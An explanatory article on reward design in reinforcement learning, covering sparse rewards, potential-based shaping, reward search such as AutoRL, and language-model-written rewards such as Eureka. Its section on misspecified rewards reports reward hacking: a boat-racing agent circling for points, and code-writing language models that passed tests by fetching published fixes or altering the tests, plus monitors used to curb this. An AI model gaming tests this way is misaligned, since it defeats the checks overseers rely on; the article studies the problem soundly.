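# Curriculum learning, bootstrapping and inverse reinforcement learning as alternatives to reward search

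## What a reward must do and why writing one is hard

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. Engineers train walking robots, game-playing programs and language models this way. People still have to write the reward, and the rewards they write commonly fail in two ways. A reward can be zero almost everywhere, which leaves the agent next to nothing to learn from. It can also be high for behaviour other than what its designer wanted, so the agent gets good at the wrong thing.

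Four families of methods respond to these failures. Reward search trains many agents on different rewards and keeps the reward whose agent does best at the real task. Curriculum learning starts the agent on easier tasks. Bootstrapping, as the term is used here, starts from something already learned, such as a rough controller. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes recordings of someone doing the task and infers a reward that would explain their behavior.

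### States, policies and returns

A state is the situation the agent is in, such as a robot's position or the arrangement of pieces on a chessboard. In each state the agent picks an action, and the rule by which it picks is its policy. The environment answers with a new state and a reward. One run of a task from start to finish is an episode. Over an episode the agent tries to maximise the return, which Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines as the sum of the rewards with later ones scaled down:

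G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the first action, r₂ the reward for the second, and so on to the end of the episode. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. In Murphy's example, γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17. Discounting therefore favours short routes. At γ = 0, only the next reward matters. If every episode has a fixed maximum length, γ can be 1, and the return is then the plain sum of the rewards.

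The value function gives the return an agent can expect on average if it starts in a given state and follows a given policy. The Q-function gives the expected return for taking a particular action in that state and following the policy afterwards. Many algorithms learn by estimating one or the other, because an agent with good Q-values can act well just by choosing the action with the highest Q-value.

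An agent's training reward can differ from its task objective. The task objective is the measure by which people judge the result, such as the share of episodes in which a robot reaches its destination. The training reward is the number the agent receives at each step while it learns. Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the distinction with Humanoid, a simulated human figure that has to learn to move. The objective can be as simple as distance travelled. The standard training reward adds terms for speed and staying alive and subtracts terms for effort and hard impacts, with weights that people chose by hand.

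Faust and colleagues give two reasons not to train on distance alone. First, the agent must explore until it happens on something that improves the measure, which can take prohibitively long. This is the sparse-reward problem. Second, the agent can cover ground in many ways, some of which nobody wants, such as running with flailing arms or rolling along the floor. This is an instance of the specification problem, in which the reward as written does not capture what its designer wants.

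### A reward that almost never comes

Rewards that match the task objective exactly tend to be sparse. Booth, Knox and colleagues give the typical form as 1 on success and 0 otherwise.

An agent has to walk down a corridor of 20 steps. It starts at position 0 and has two actions at every position. The correct action moves it forward one position, and the other ends the episode. The correct action may change from one position to the next, so the agent has 20 separate choices to learn. The environment gives a reward of 1 when the agent completes the twentieth step and 0 otherwise. With γ = 1, a complete walk has a return of 1 and anything less has a return of 0, so the training reward agrees perfectly with the task objective.

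An untrained agent that picks actions at random has a 1/2 chance of getting past each of the 20 steps, so it completes the walk about once in 2²⁰ episodes, or 1.05 million. After that many episodes, there is still about a 37% chance that it has never succeeded. Random episodes last about two steps on average, so a fast simulator can run a million of them, but a physical robot can't. Simulation also stops being enough as the walk gets longer, because at 40 steps the odds fall to about one in 1.1 trillion. Until the first success, every return is 0, so the returns give the agent no reason to prefer one action over another.

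The difficulty varies greatly along the corridor. Under the random policy, the value of position 19, one step from the end, is 1/2. The value of position 18 is 1/4, and it halves with each further step back, until at the start it is slightly under one in a million. An agent near the end would learn quickly.

The same problem arises when an automatic check grades a language model's work. *MiMo-V2.6* (Xiaomi LLM-Core team, 2026) describes training in which the model attempts each task 16 times. The team discards any task on which all 16 attempts fail or all 16 pass, because the training needs differences between attempts to determine how to adjust the model.

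### A reward for the wrong thing

The corridor's reward is at least correct. A misspecified reward does harm when learning goes well, because a more capable agent is better at finding whatever earns reward, intended or not. NIST, the US standards institute, calls it reward hacking when training converges on unintended solutions that earn a high reward.

The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, 2016), which describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit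 them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

Ten years later, the problem appeared in training language models to write software. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes training tasks that Alibaba's Qwen Team built from real bug fixes on the code-hosting site GitHub. The team restored each project to its state before the fix, asked the model to repair it, and used a suite of automatic tests to give a pass-or-fail reward. Such verifiable rewards are easy to compute and don't depend on a judge's opinion. But the tests check only the final state of the code, and in some runs the model passed them in ways no engineer would accept, such as fetching the published fix or altering the tests.

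Some of these shortcuts were associated with a higher pass rate. The model retrieved a ready-made solution in 4.32% of runs, and 72.34% of those runs passed, against 59.99% of runs overall. The association is weak (a correlation of 0.054), but it means that rewarding passes would tend to favour a policy that copies. In the same data, only 47.29% of the runs in which the model tampered with the tests passed.

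The team then added a judge that screens out badly built tasks and a monitor that reviews each whole run. On three variants of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, the share of tasks that the model resolved by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share it resolved cleanly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. However, a monitor can count only the shortcuts it detects, and the team expects stronger models to find new ones. It concludes that no fixed reward function can stay effective as the model trained on it improves.

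Automatic tests also sometimes fail correct work. The Qwen Team found that poor tasks were much more common among those its model never solved. These tasks had instructions too vague to act on, or tests that checked something else. Some tests in its examples required the output to contain a typo. A model gets zero reward on such a task however good it is, so ordering tasks by how often a model solves them confuses flawed tasks with hard ones that have a sparse reward.

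Xiaomi's team also had to deal with reward hacking, and built what it calls a multi-layer defence against it to keep the training of *MiMo-V2.6* stable. Finished models show signs of progress. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) relays a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat during complex tasks.

### Adding hints without changing the goal

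The obvious fix for a sparse reward is to give intermediate rewards, which researchers call reward shaping. According to Booth and colleagues, experts usually replace the sparse measure with a denser reward that they find by trial and error.

An agent that is rewarded for progress can end up pursuing those rewards instead of the goal. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. In Klassen's simplified numerical example, each step has a reward of −1, arriving has a reward of 100, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back gives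 −1, so an agent that goes back and forth forever gains 1 per round trip and collects more reward than one that arrives.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that Klassen was presenting, found the form of bonus that avoids this. Give every state s a score Φ(s), its potential, which can be any number at all. Then, for each move from a state s to a next state s', add to the reward

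F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

By the theorem, the new and old rewards have the same best policies. A step back now subtracts as much potential as the step forward added, so a loop yields no extra reward.

The reason is easiest to see with γ = 1. Over an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms are Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), and so on. Every potential between the first and last is added once and subtracted once, so the sum is the last potential minus the first. If every episode ends with potential 0, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, and their order stays the same. The terms still cancel with discounting, because the γ in front of Φ(s') matches the extra factor of γ on the following step.

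The formal proof uses the Q-function. The best achievable Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action equals its expected reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and rearranging gives the same equation for Q(s, a) − Φ(s), with F added to the reward. Shaping therefore subtracts the same Φ(s) from the Q-values of all actions in a state, so the best action remains the best. Klassen adds that the identity holds for every policy, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

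*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive constant, may make a worse policy optimal under the new reward.

In the corridor, the natural potential is progress: Φ(s) = s/20 at position s, and 0 once the episode is over, whether it ended in success or in failure. With γ = 1 the rewards become:

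| Move | Original reward | Added term F | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right step from position 0 to 18 | 0 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Right step from position 19, which completes the walk | 1 | −0.95 | +0.05 |
| Wrong step from position s | 0 | −s/20 | −s/20 |

A complete walk earns 20 × 0.05 = 1. An agent that goes wrong at position 10 has collected 0.50 by then and immediately loses it, for a total of 0. Every episode has the same total as it had without shaping.

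Whether potential-based shaping helps therefore depends on how the agent learns. A method that uses only episode totals, as many evolutionary algorithms do, still gets a million zeros before its first 1. The training objective for MiMo-V2.6 also weights every token the model wrote by a single score for the whole attempt, so shaping would not change how attempts at the same task compare.

Shaping helps a learner that updates after each step. Suppose the learner keeps an estimated Q-value for each action at each position, starts them all at 0, always takes the action with the higher estimate and breaks ties with a coin toss. Without shaping, all the estimates stay at 0 until the first success, which takes about a million episodes. With shaping, one right step raises the estimate for that action above 0, and one wrong step anywhere past the start lowers it below 0. The learner therefore makes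 at most one mistake at each position past the start, and on average it fails between ten and eleven times before it completes the walk.

Wiewiora explains this gain in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. A learner that receives the shaping terms makes the same updates as one that receives the original reward but starts with its Q-values set to the potential. In the corridor, the starting estimate would be s/20 for both actions at position s. Shaping of this kind therefore amounts to a first guess at the value function, and how much it helps depends on how good the guess is. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the best achievable value, but anyone who knew that value would already have solved the task.

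If the designer gave 0.05 for each right step and no penalty for a wrong one, an agent that failed at position 10 would keep its 0.50, and even a method that uses only total reward could tell a longer walk from a shorter one. Dropping the penalty does no harm in the corridor because the agent can't go back and collect the same 0.05 twice, but the boat could go back and collect the same rewards again.

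DeepMind (2020) in fact describes the CoastRunners targets as a shaping reward that was not potential-based, and so changed the best policy from racing to circling. OpenAI's own account is a little different: the score for hitting targets was the only reward, with nothing underneath it for finishing. The difference matters for the remedy. If finishing is the underlying reward and the targets are hints, a potential-based version of the hints would take away the profit in circling. If the score is the underlying reward, circling is what it asks for, and the theorem guarantees that potential-based shaping will preserve it. Shaping of this kind can ease the sparse-reward problem. It cannot touch the specification problem. (The same invariance limits what anyone can infer about a reward by watching behaviour, since, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation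 and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show, several rewards can fit even unlimited data equally well.)

### Where the comparison comes from

Someone still has to supply the hints. Two papers from Google automated part of that work with AutoRL, a method that searches over the weights in a training reward. They also compared AutoRL with other approaches, and the following sections examine that comparison. In *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018) name three main ways of handling sparse rewards: curriculum learning, bootstrapping and reward shaping. They treat their own search as a form of shaping. A year later, Faust and colleagues listed curriculum learning, bootstrapping and IRL alongside shaping as methods of reward design. They point out that their search keeps the difficulty of the task constant, trains every policy from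 scratch and requires no demonstrations, which are recorded examples of the task done well.

A curriculum and bootstrapping both help an agent reach a reward that someone has already written, whereas inverse reinforcement learning produces a reward where there was none. According to both papers, reward search could also be combined with a curriculum or with bootstrapping.

The literature uses "bootstrapping" for three unrelated things. Chiang and colleagues bootstrap from a policy, meaning that training starts from a policy an engineer wrote by hand, or from recorded episodes, instead of from random behaviour. This changes how often the agent receives the reward but not the reward itself.

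A bootstrapped reward is one that the learner computes from its own current estimates or answers. For example, a language model might answer the same question many times and receive a reward for each answer that agrees with the majority. Nothing outside the model checks the answers, so if the majority answer is wrong, the model is rewarded for giving it.

The oldest use of "bootstrapping" is technical and concerns value estimates. An algorithm that bootstraps in this sense corrects its estimate for one state using its current estimate for the next, without waiting for the episode to end. The value updates in Murphy's overview work this way, using the current estimate in place of the unknown true value. In the corridor, once the estimate for position 19 has risen above 0, an agent that steps from 18 to 19 can raise its estimate for 18, even if it goes wrong on the next move. But the estimate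 for position 19 can rise only after the agent has completed the walk at least once, so with the original reward this kind of bootstrapping does not shorten the wait for the first success.

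## Searching over reward parameters

Shaping leaves the designer to guess which hints will help an agent. Reward search tests such guesses by training an agent on each one.

### The optimal reward problem

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) turned this idea into a precise problem, motivated by how animals learn. Evolution favours animals that leave offspring, but an individual animal learns from other signals, such as hunger and pain. Singh and colleagues call the measure that evolution selects for "fitness", which is equivalent to the task objective.

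Their problem has four ingredients: an agent A with a fixed way of learning, a set R of possible rewards, a range of environments, and a fitness function F that scores an agent's whole life. The optimal reward r* is the member of R with the highest average fitness:

r* = argmax E[F(h)], taken over all r in R.

Here h is the history that results when agent A learns from reward r in a randomly drawn environment, and E is the average over environments and chance events. The agent searches for good behaviour within each lifetime, and the designer uses many such lifetimes to search for a good reward. If R includes the task objective, the optimal reward can't do worse on average than using the objective as the reward.

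Singh and colleagues tested this in a simulated world called the hungry-thirsty domain. An agent lives for 75,000 steps on a 6 × 6 grid divided by walls, with food in one corner and water in another. It can move, eat or drink. Eating works only at the food and only when the agent isn't thirsty, and it relieves hunger for one step. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Fitness is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry, so drinking does not raise it directly. The food and water change corners from one life to the next, so each agent has to learn its own route.

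The reward could depend only on hunger and thirst, which takes four numbers. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 such rewards on agents that used Q-learning, a method that learns a Q-value for each action in each state. This was the best one:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry most of the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, the reward is 0.04 lower per step when the agent is thirsty. Every reward that beat the best hunger-only reward penalised thirst in this way, and fitness peaked sharply at a penalty of 0.04. Some other rewards kept agents free of thirst for much longer, but those agents ate too little.

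The small penalty for hunger probably helped too. The Q-values started near 0, so actions that didn't lead to food soon had lower values than untried ones, and the agent explored more. Rewards that were positive for eating and 0 otherwise didn't encourage exploration in this way, and they did very badly.

A second experiment used boxes that the agent had to open to get food. In one version the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so no behaviour could raise fitness during that time. The best of 54,000 rewards penalised a hungry agent less when a box was half open. Agents learned to open boxes while they were still empty, and could start eating as soon as food appeared.

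Trying every combination of parameters soon becomes impractical as their number grows. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) instead used genetic programming, which evolves small programs by varying and recombining the better ones. Given the same two inputs, hunger and thirst, genetic programming found a better reward than the exhaustive search had, because it wasn't limited to preset values. Adding two or four irrelevant inputs slowed it relatively little.

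### Why a limited learner can do better on another reward

An agent with no limits on its time, computation or information would find the best behaviour for the task objective directly, so only a limited agent can gain from a different reward. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) lists this among the known results on the optimal reward problem.

The limit is often learning time. In *The Optimal Reward Problem*, Sorg (2011) put a Q-learning agent on a grid with worms in one corner and fish in another. The designer valued a fish at 1 and a worm at 0.04. To get a fish, the agent had to pick up a worm and carry it past walls without eating it. Learning to do this took about 12,000 steps. Sorg then searched for the best reward for agent lifetimes from 1,000 to 50,000 steps.

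For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward function gave a high reward for worms and a heavy penalty for fish, the reverse of the designer's preference. An agent could learn to fish in that time, but too little of its life remained to benefit from it. From 26,000 steps on, the best reward function rewarded fish and penalised worms, which kept the agent from eating its bait. Agents that learned from the designer's own ranking did not benefit from fishing until lifetimes reached about 40,000 steps.

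An agent's model of its environment can also be wrong. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues built a world of three dead-end corridors with a worm at the end of one. Whenever the agent eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor, and the agent can't see it from a distance. The agent learns a model from experience and plans with it, but the model assumes that the presence of a worm depends only on what the agent can currently observe, so it predicts worms in places where the agent has found them before.

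The researchers searched over two weights, one for eating and one for taking actions that the agent had not taken recently in the same situation. Each agent lived for 10,000 steps:

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on neglected actions | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

Agents rewarded only for eating usually got stuck and did far worse than agents that moved at random. The best reward kept agents checking the corridors in turn. Potential-based shaping could not have produced this behavior, because it leaves the best policy unchanged, and the stuck agents were already following the best policy according to their models.

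### How AutoRL works

AutoRL applies reward search to neural networks that control robots. In the study by Chiang and colleagues, a simulated wheeled robot learned to drive to a goal without hitting anything, guided by 64 noisy laser distance readings. The search goes as follows:

1. The designer defines the task objective and a list of reward terms. The training reward is the sum of the terms, each multiplied by a weight.
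2. The program draws 100 sets of weights at random and trains an agent on each in parallel. Every agent starts from scratch and uses the same network sizes and the same learning algorithm, DDPG, which handles continuous actions such as speed and turning rate.
3. When an agent finishes training, the program measures how often it achieves the task objective. The reward it collected doesn't count.
4. An optimiser uses all the weights and scores so far to propose another set of weights, and a new agent starts training on them.
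5. After 1,000 agents, the program keeps the weights whose agent had the highest score.

The optimiser is "black-box", meaning it needs only the weights and scores, not a formula connecting them. Chiang and colleagues used CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that samples new candidates around the better ones it has found. In a second round, they kept the reward fixed and searched for the best network sizes. They separated the rounds because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Six weights with ten possible values each already have a million combinations.

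For driving to a goal, the search found these weights:

| Term | Value at each step | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 | −0.446 |
| Distance to goal | minus the distance | 0.333 |
| Collision | 1 if the robot hits something | −0.120 |
| Turning | minus the turning speed | 0.153 |
| Clearance | distance to the nearest obstacle | 0.671 |
| Goal | 1 on arrival | 16.081 |

(The algorithm's description gives a search range of 0 to 1, so the search must have used a different range or scaling for at least the goal term.)

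A person would be unlikely to pick these numbers. The penalty for a collision is only about a quarter of the penalty for one time step. Under this reward, a robot standing still 1 metre from the goal and 2 metres from the nearest obstacle would gain about 0.56 per step. At five steps per second, it would collect more than the arrival bonus in under six seconds. If arriving ends the episode, waiting could therefore earn more reward than arriving. The trained robot usually did reach the goal, which was all the search tested. AutoRL scores the policy that one algorithm learns in a limited time, which can differ from the best policy under the reward.

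### What the searches achieved

The navigation search took 12 days to train 1,000 agents, 100 at a time, for 5 million steps each. Each agent got the equivalent of about 12 days of driving experience, or almost 32 years across all agents, so a search like this has to run in simulation.

On the training task, the winning agent scored 0.90, compared with 0.54 for an agent with a hand-tuned reward. The difference was much smaller in three larger office buildings where neither agent had trained, with 89% of runs succeeding with the searched reward and 86.5% with the hand-tuned one. The 26% improvement reported in the study's abstract is over a conventional planning method. On a companion task, following a long route through the same buildings, 98.7% of runs succeeded with the searched reward and 88.3% with the hand-tuned one.

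Differences in measurement may explain part of the gap between 0.90 and 0.54. Training episodes lasted 100 seconds, but the researchers allowed more time in the new buildings. The hand-tuned robot twirled, alternating between forward and reverse, so it took longer paths and could benefit more from the extra time. The search also adjusted the radius within which the robot counts as having arrived, settling on 1 metre, while the task description gives 0.25. If the training score used the larger radius, the search had made a high score easier to get.

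The searched policies transferred to a physical robot, which covered about 240 metres in three runs without a collision. They also drove more smoothly than the hand-tuned robot, whose reversing was a handicap because its laser did not cover the area behind it.

In a harder test, Faust and colleagues compared AutoRL with a hyperparameter search given the same training budget. AutoRL changed only the weights of terms already in the standard reward. The other search kept that reward and tuned the learning algorithm's settings, such as its learning rate. Each search trained up to 1,000 agents on each of four tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator: a four-legged "ant", a two-legged walker, a humanoid learning to stand up and a humanoid learning to travel. The researchers ran the comparison with two learning algorithms, SAC, which reuses old experience, and PPO, which learns from fresh experience.

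With SAC, reward search did better on all four tasks. The margin was small on the simpler ones but 489% on the travelling humanoid, so the agent went almost six times as far. With PPO, reward search did better only on the walker and the travelling humanoid. The 489% figure is the most favourable of eight comparisons, but reward search generally did better on complex tasks.

Faust and colleagues also varied the score that picks the winner. One version used only distance or height, and the other used the standard reward with its hand-chosen weights. The simple score generally produced comparable agents, and on the travelling humanoid it produced the ones that went farthest. A designer can therefore leave the weights to the search, but someone still has to choose the reward's terms. The later system Eureka uses a language model to choose them.

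### Adjusting the reward during one training run

An approach that needs less computation is to adjust the reward while a single agent learns. Sorg, Singh and Lewis introduced what they believed to be the first such algorithm in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010). Their agent scores each action by using a model of its world to plan a few steps ahead under its current reward. It then chooses at random, favouring actions with higher scores. A small change in a reward parameter changes the scores, and so the probability of each action. The algorithm calculates this effect and, when the agent achieves something the designer values, adjusts the parameters to make the agent's recent actions more likely.

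The researchers tested it in the world of three corridors, this time with the worm in view. Adapting the reward helped agents that planned fewer than six steps ahead eat more worms, but it didn't help those that planned six steps ahead, because the worm was never farther away than that. In another test, the agent's model left out the walls between the corridors. Learning took more than ten times as long, but the adapted reward eventually made up for the bad model.

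That algorithm requires an agent that plans. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, extended the idea to agents that learn a policy directly. Write θ for the parameters of the policy and η for the parameters of a learned bonus, which the agent receives on top of the task reward. Let J be the expected task return and J⁺ the expected return with the bonus included. After each batch of experience, the algorithm first improves the policy using both rewards:

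θ' = θ + α · ∂J⁺/∂θ

It then works out how a different bonus would have changed that update, and whether the change would have increased the task return:

dJ/dη = (∂J/∂θ') · (∂θ'/∂η)

Finally, it adjusts the bonus in that direction, η' = η + β · dJ/dη. Here α and β are the step sizes. The policy learns from the task reward and the bonus together, while the bonus changes only to improve the task return. To save data, the algorithm uses the same experience for both updates and corrects for the change in the policy between them.

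Zheng and colleagues compared this method with a standard learner, A2C, on 15 Atari games, with five runs of 50 million steps per game. They also tested it with PPO in MuJoCo. The learned bonus improved performance in most, but not all, of the games and tasks. On Atari, they tried six values of one extra setting and four of a second and plotted the best results, while A2C kept its usual settings. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the extra tuning.

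*Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022) extends the approach with a constraint. It tries to identify the goal behind the rewards and trains the bonus to keep the agent's motivation close to the one the task reward produces.

Even a small search uses computation that the agent could have spent on the task. Bratman and colleagues therefore distinguish weak mitigation, which means showing that a better reward exists, from strong mitigation, which means showing that finding it is worth the computation. They gave two agents the same computing time per decision. One spent all of it planning for the task objective, and the other spent some of it improving its reward. The second agent did better in several small worlds and in Othello. AutoRL's win over hyperparameter tuning is similar evidence because both searches had the same budget, but its win over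 a single hand-tuned agent is evidence only if one also counts the hours people spent tuning.

### When the search has nothing to rank

A search can pick the best candidate only if some candidates score higher than others. Suppose the only reward term in the twenty-step corridor is a bonus for finishing, and the search varies the weight of that bonus. The weight has no effect on an agent that never finishes, because the agent never receives the bonus. If 1,000 agents each get 100 episodes, there is about a 91% chance that none of them finishes. All the scores are then 0, and the optimiser can't rank the weights.

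The gradient methods fail here too. Both multiply the update to the reward parameters by the task reward, so the parameters don't move towards anything useful until the first success.

If the designer adds a second term that rewards each correct step, with a weight between −1 and 1, the simple Q-learner from the earlier corridor example learns the whole walk with any positive weight, after about 20 failures on average. With a negative weight, it learns to end the episode at once. About half of the first 100 random weights therefore work, so the search finds one almost immediately. It succeeds only because the designer had already thought of rewarding progress.

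Even with good terms, an all-or-nothing objective can hide progress. In Faust and colleagues' example, the humanoid has to stand up, and few agents reach the target height of about 1.4 metres. Many level off at 0.4, 0.6 or 0.75 metres, where they have probably learned to sit up or rise onto one knee. An all-or-nothing score counts them all as failures, so the search can't build on the better ones. The researchers scored agents by height instead. The equivalent in the corridor is to score agents by how far they get.

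The navigation study could use an all-or-nothing score because many of its goals were easy. Faust and colleagues point out that, even under a poor reward, a robot will sometimes reach a nearby goal with few obstacles in the way. These easy cases produce the first differences in score that the optimiser can use to compare rewards.

A graded score is easier to search with, but it can favour the wrong behaviour. When Faust and colleagues selected standing agents by the standard reward, the SAC winner was the only policy that stood up fully, but it then fell and got up again in a loop. When they selected by height alone, the winner rose stably to just above kneeling. Neither behaviour is what most people mean by standing up. Reward search does not correct a mistaken objective. If the objective in the boat race were the game score, a search would favour whichever reward produced the highest-scoring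 circling.

### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

The best reward depends on the learning algorithm as well as the task. For the travelling humanoid with distance as the objective, the search weighted impact about a third as heavily as speed when using SAC, but more than four times as heavily when using PPO. Each set of weights comes from a single search, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

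Booth, Knox and colleagues tested this dependence on a much larger scale in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). They returned to the hungry-thirsty domain, with episodes of 200 steps, and chose each of the four reward values from nine numbers. Removing the obviously wrong rewards left 5,196. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each reward for 2,000 episodes, then repeated the experiment with different discount factors and learning rates. If the quality of a reward didn't depend on these settings, the rankings should have stayed much the same.

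Rankings of reward functions hardly agreed when the discount factor or learning rate changed. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones, was 0.04 to 0.12 between different discount factors and 0.11 between two learning rates. For example, one reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 repeats, its agents averaged roughly 94,000 steps without hunger during training at a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 13,000 at 0.99.

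Booth and colleagues then compared four algorithms on 107 rewards that human experts had written, and τ ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. In the most extreme case, the same reward scored 232,055 with the algorithm DDQN and 107 with A2C. That gap was partly luck, since it was the largest of many. When the researchers ran the pair another 30 times, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, still a ninefold difference.

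Some of the disagreement between rankings is probably noise too, because each score averaged only ten agents. All of the study's results also come from one small gridworld. The study added up performance over all of training, so a reward that made an agent learn slowly scored badly even if the agent was good by the end. AutoRL scores only the finished policy, which may make its rankings less sensitive to the algorithm.

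The optimal reward problem defines the best reward for a particular agent, so the best reward changes with the agent. This matters if the designer reuses the reward with another algorithm or uses it to compare algorithms, but not if they only need the trained robot. Booth and colleagues also suggest that AutoRL may lose performance by choosing a reward before tuning the network, since the best reward may change with the network. Tuning them together would avoid this, but the search would be far larger.

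Replacing the task objective with a different reward doesn't always help, either. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the task objective, which gives 1 when the agent isn't hungry and 0 when it is.

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning design a reward by hand. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted their reward. The researchers counted a reward as overfitted if the same person had tried and rejected another that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms.

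More seriously, 53% of all participants submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for at least some positions of the food and water. Most had scored each state by how good it seemed, without considering how the rewards would add up over time. One participant gave 0.3 per step for being hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever. A search that scored rewards by how much food the agent ate would reject this one as soon as an agent learned that policy.

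## Searching over reward code written by a language model

AutoRL could change the weight of each reward term, but it couldn't add a term. A search over programs has no fixed list of terms, because a program can combine any of the simulator's variables in any formula. There are also far more possible programs to search, and nearly all of them are useless. Niekum's genetic programming varied programs at random, which was practical with a handful of inputs. A large language model trained on human-written code produces better candidates than random variation. It can infer what a variable measures from its name, and it often writes a plausible reward on the first attempt.

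Given the corridor's source code, a language model would find a variable for the agent's position and could write a term that rewards an increase in it. With AutoRL, the designer had to supply that idea. Not every candidate the model writes needs such a term. If one in ten rewarded progress, a batch of 16 would include at least one about 81% of the time, and the simple Q-learner could learn the whole walk from that candidate's reward.

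### How Eureka works

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, built the search that most later work starts from. It goes as follows:

1. The program gives GPT-4 a description of the task and the simulator's source code, leaving out any existing reward. The prompt includes general advice on writing rewards but nothing specific to the task.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions in Python, each independently of the others. Each function must also report its separate terms, such as one for distance and one for speed.
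3. The program trains an agent on each reward that runs without errors, and scores the agents on the task objective.
4. It takes the best reward of the round and summarises its training in text, listing the values of each term and of the task objective at intervals.
5. GPT-4 receives that reward and the summary, and writes 16 revisions. After five rounds, the program keeps the best reward from any round.

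Ma and colleagues ran the whole search five times per task, for a total of 400 candidates per task. Each working candidate needs its own training run, so Eureka uses Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs on graphics processors and can make learning up to a thousand times faster.

The large batch protects against bugs. On every task, at least one of the first 16 programs ran. The summary gives GPT-4 evidence of why a reward worked or failed, which a single score can't provide. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the task scores, the average result on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%. The summary could also help when every score is zero. In the corridor, it would show the progress term rising long before any agent completed the walk.

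In one example from the paper, GPT-4 revised a reward for turning an object in a robot hand. The first version added the distance d between the fingertips and the object to the reward, so the reward rose as the fingers moved away from the object. GPT-4 replaced d with e^(−10d), raised a constant in the rotation term from 20 to 30, and added a penalty for spinning too fast. A search over weights could have reduced the weight on the distance term, but it couldn't have changed the term's formula or added the penalty.

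### Comparing Eureka with human-written rewards

The test covered 29 tasks and ten kinds of robot, and 20 of the tasks needed a pair of robot hands. The human baseline for each benchmark task was the reward written by the researchers who designed the task. Ma and colleagues trained every agent with settings that had been tuned for those human rewards, which favoured the baseline. But Eureka could choose from 400 candidates, while the baseline was a single finished reward, so the comparison doesn't show what an expert could do with 400 trials.

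Ma and colleagues report that Eureka outperformed the human rewards on 83% of tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% appears to include ties, because it is also the share of tasks on which Eureka matched or exceeded the human reward (all nine of the original Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones, or 24 of 29).

Most of the successful rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, and a few correlated negatively. The correlation was lower on harder tasks, where Ma and colleagues suspect human rewards are further from the best possible reward. Eureka also improved on human rewards when it started from them. Ma and colleagues suggest that people generally know which variables matter but are less good at turning them into a reward. This fits the mistakes Booth and colleagues saw in rewards written by hand.

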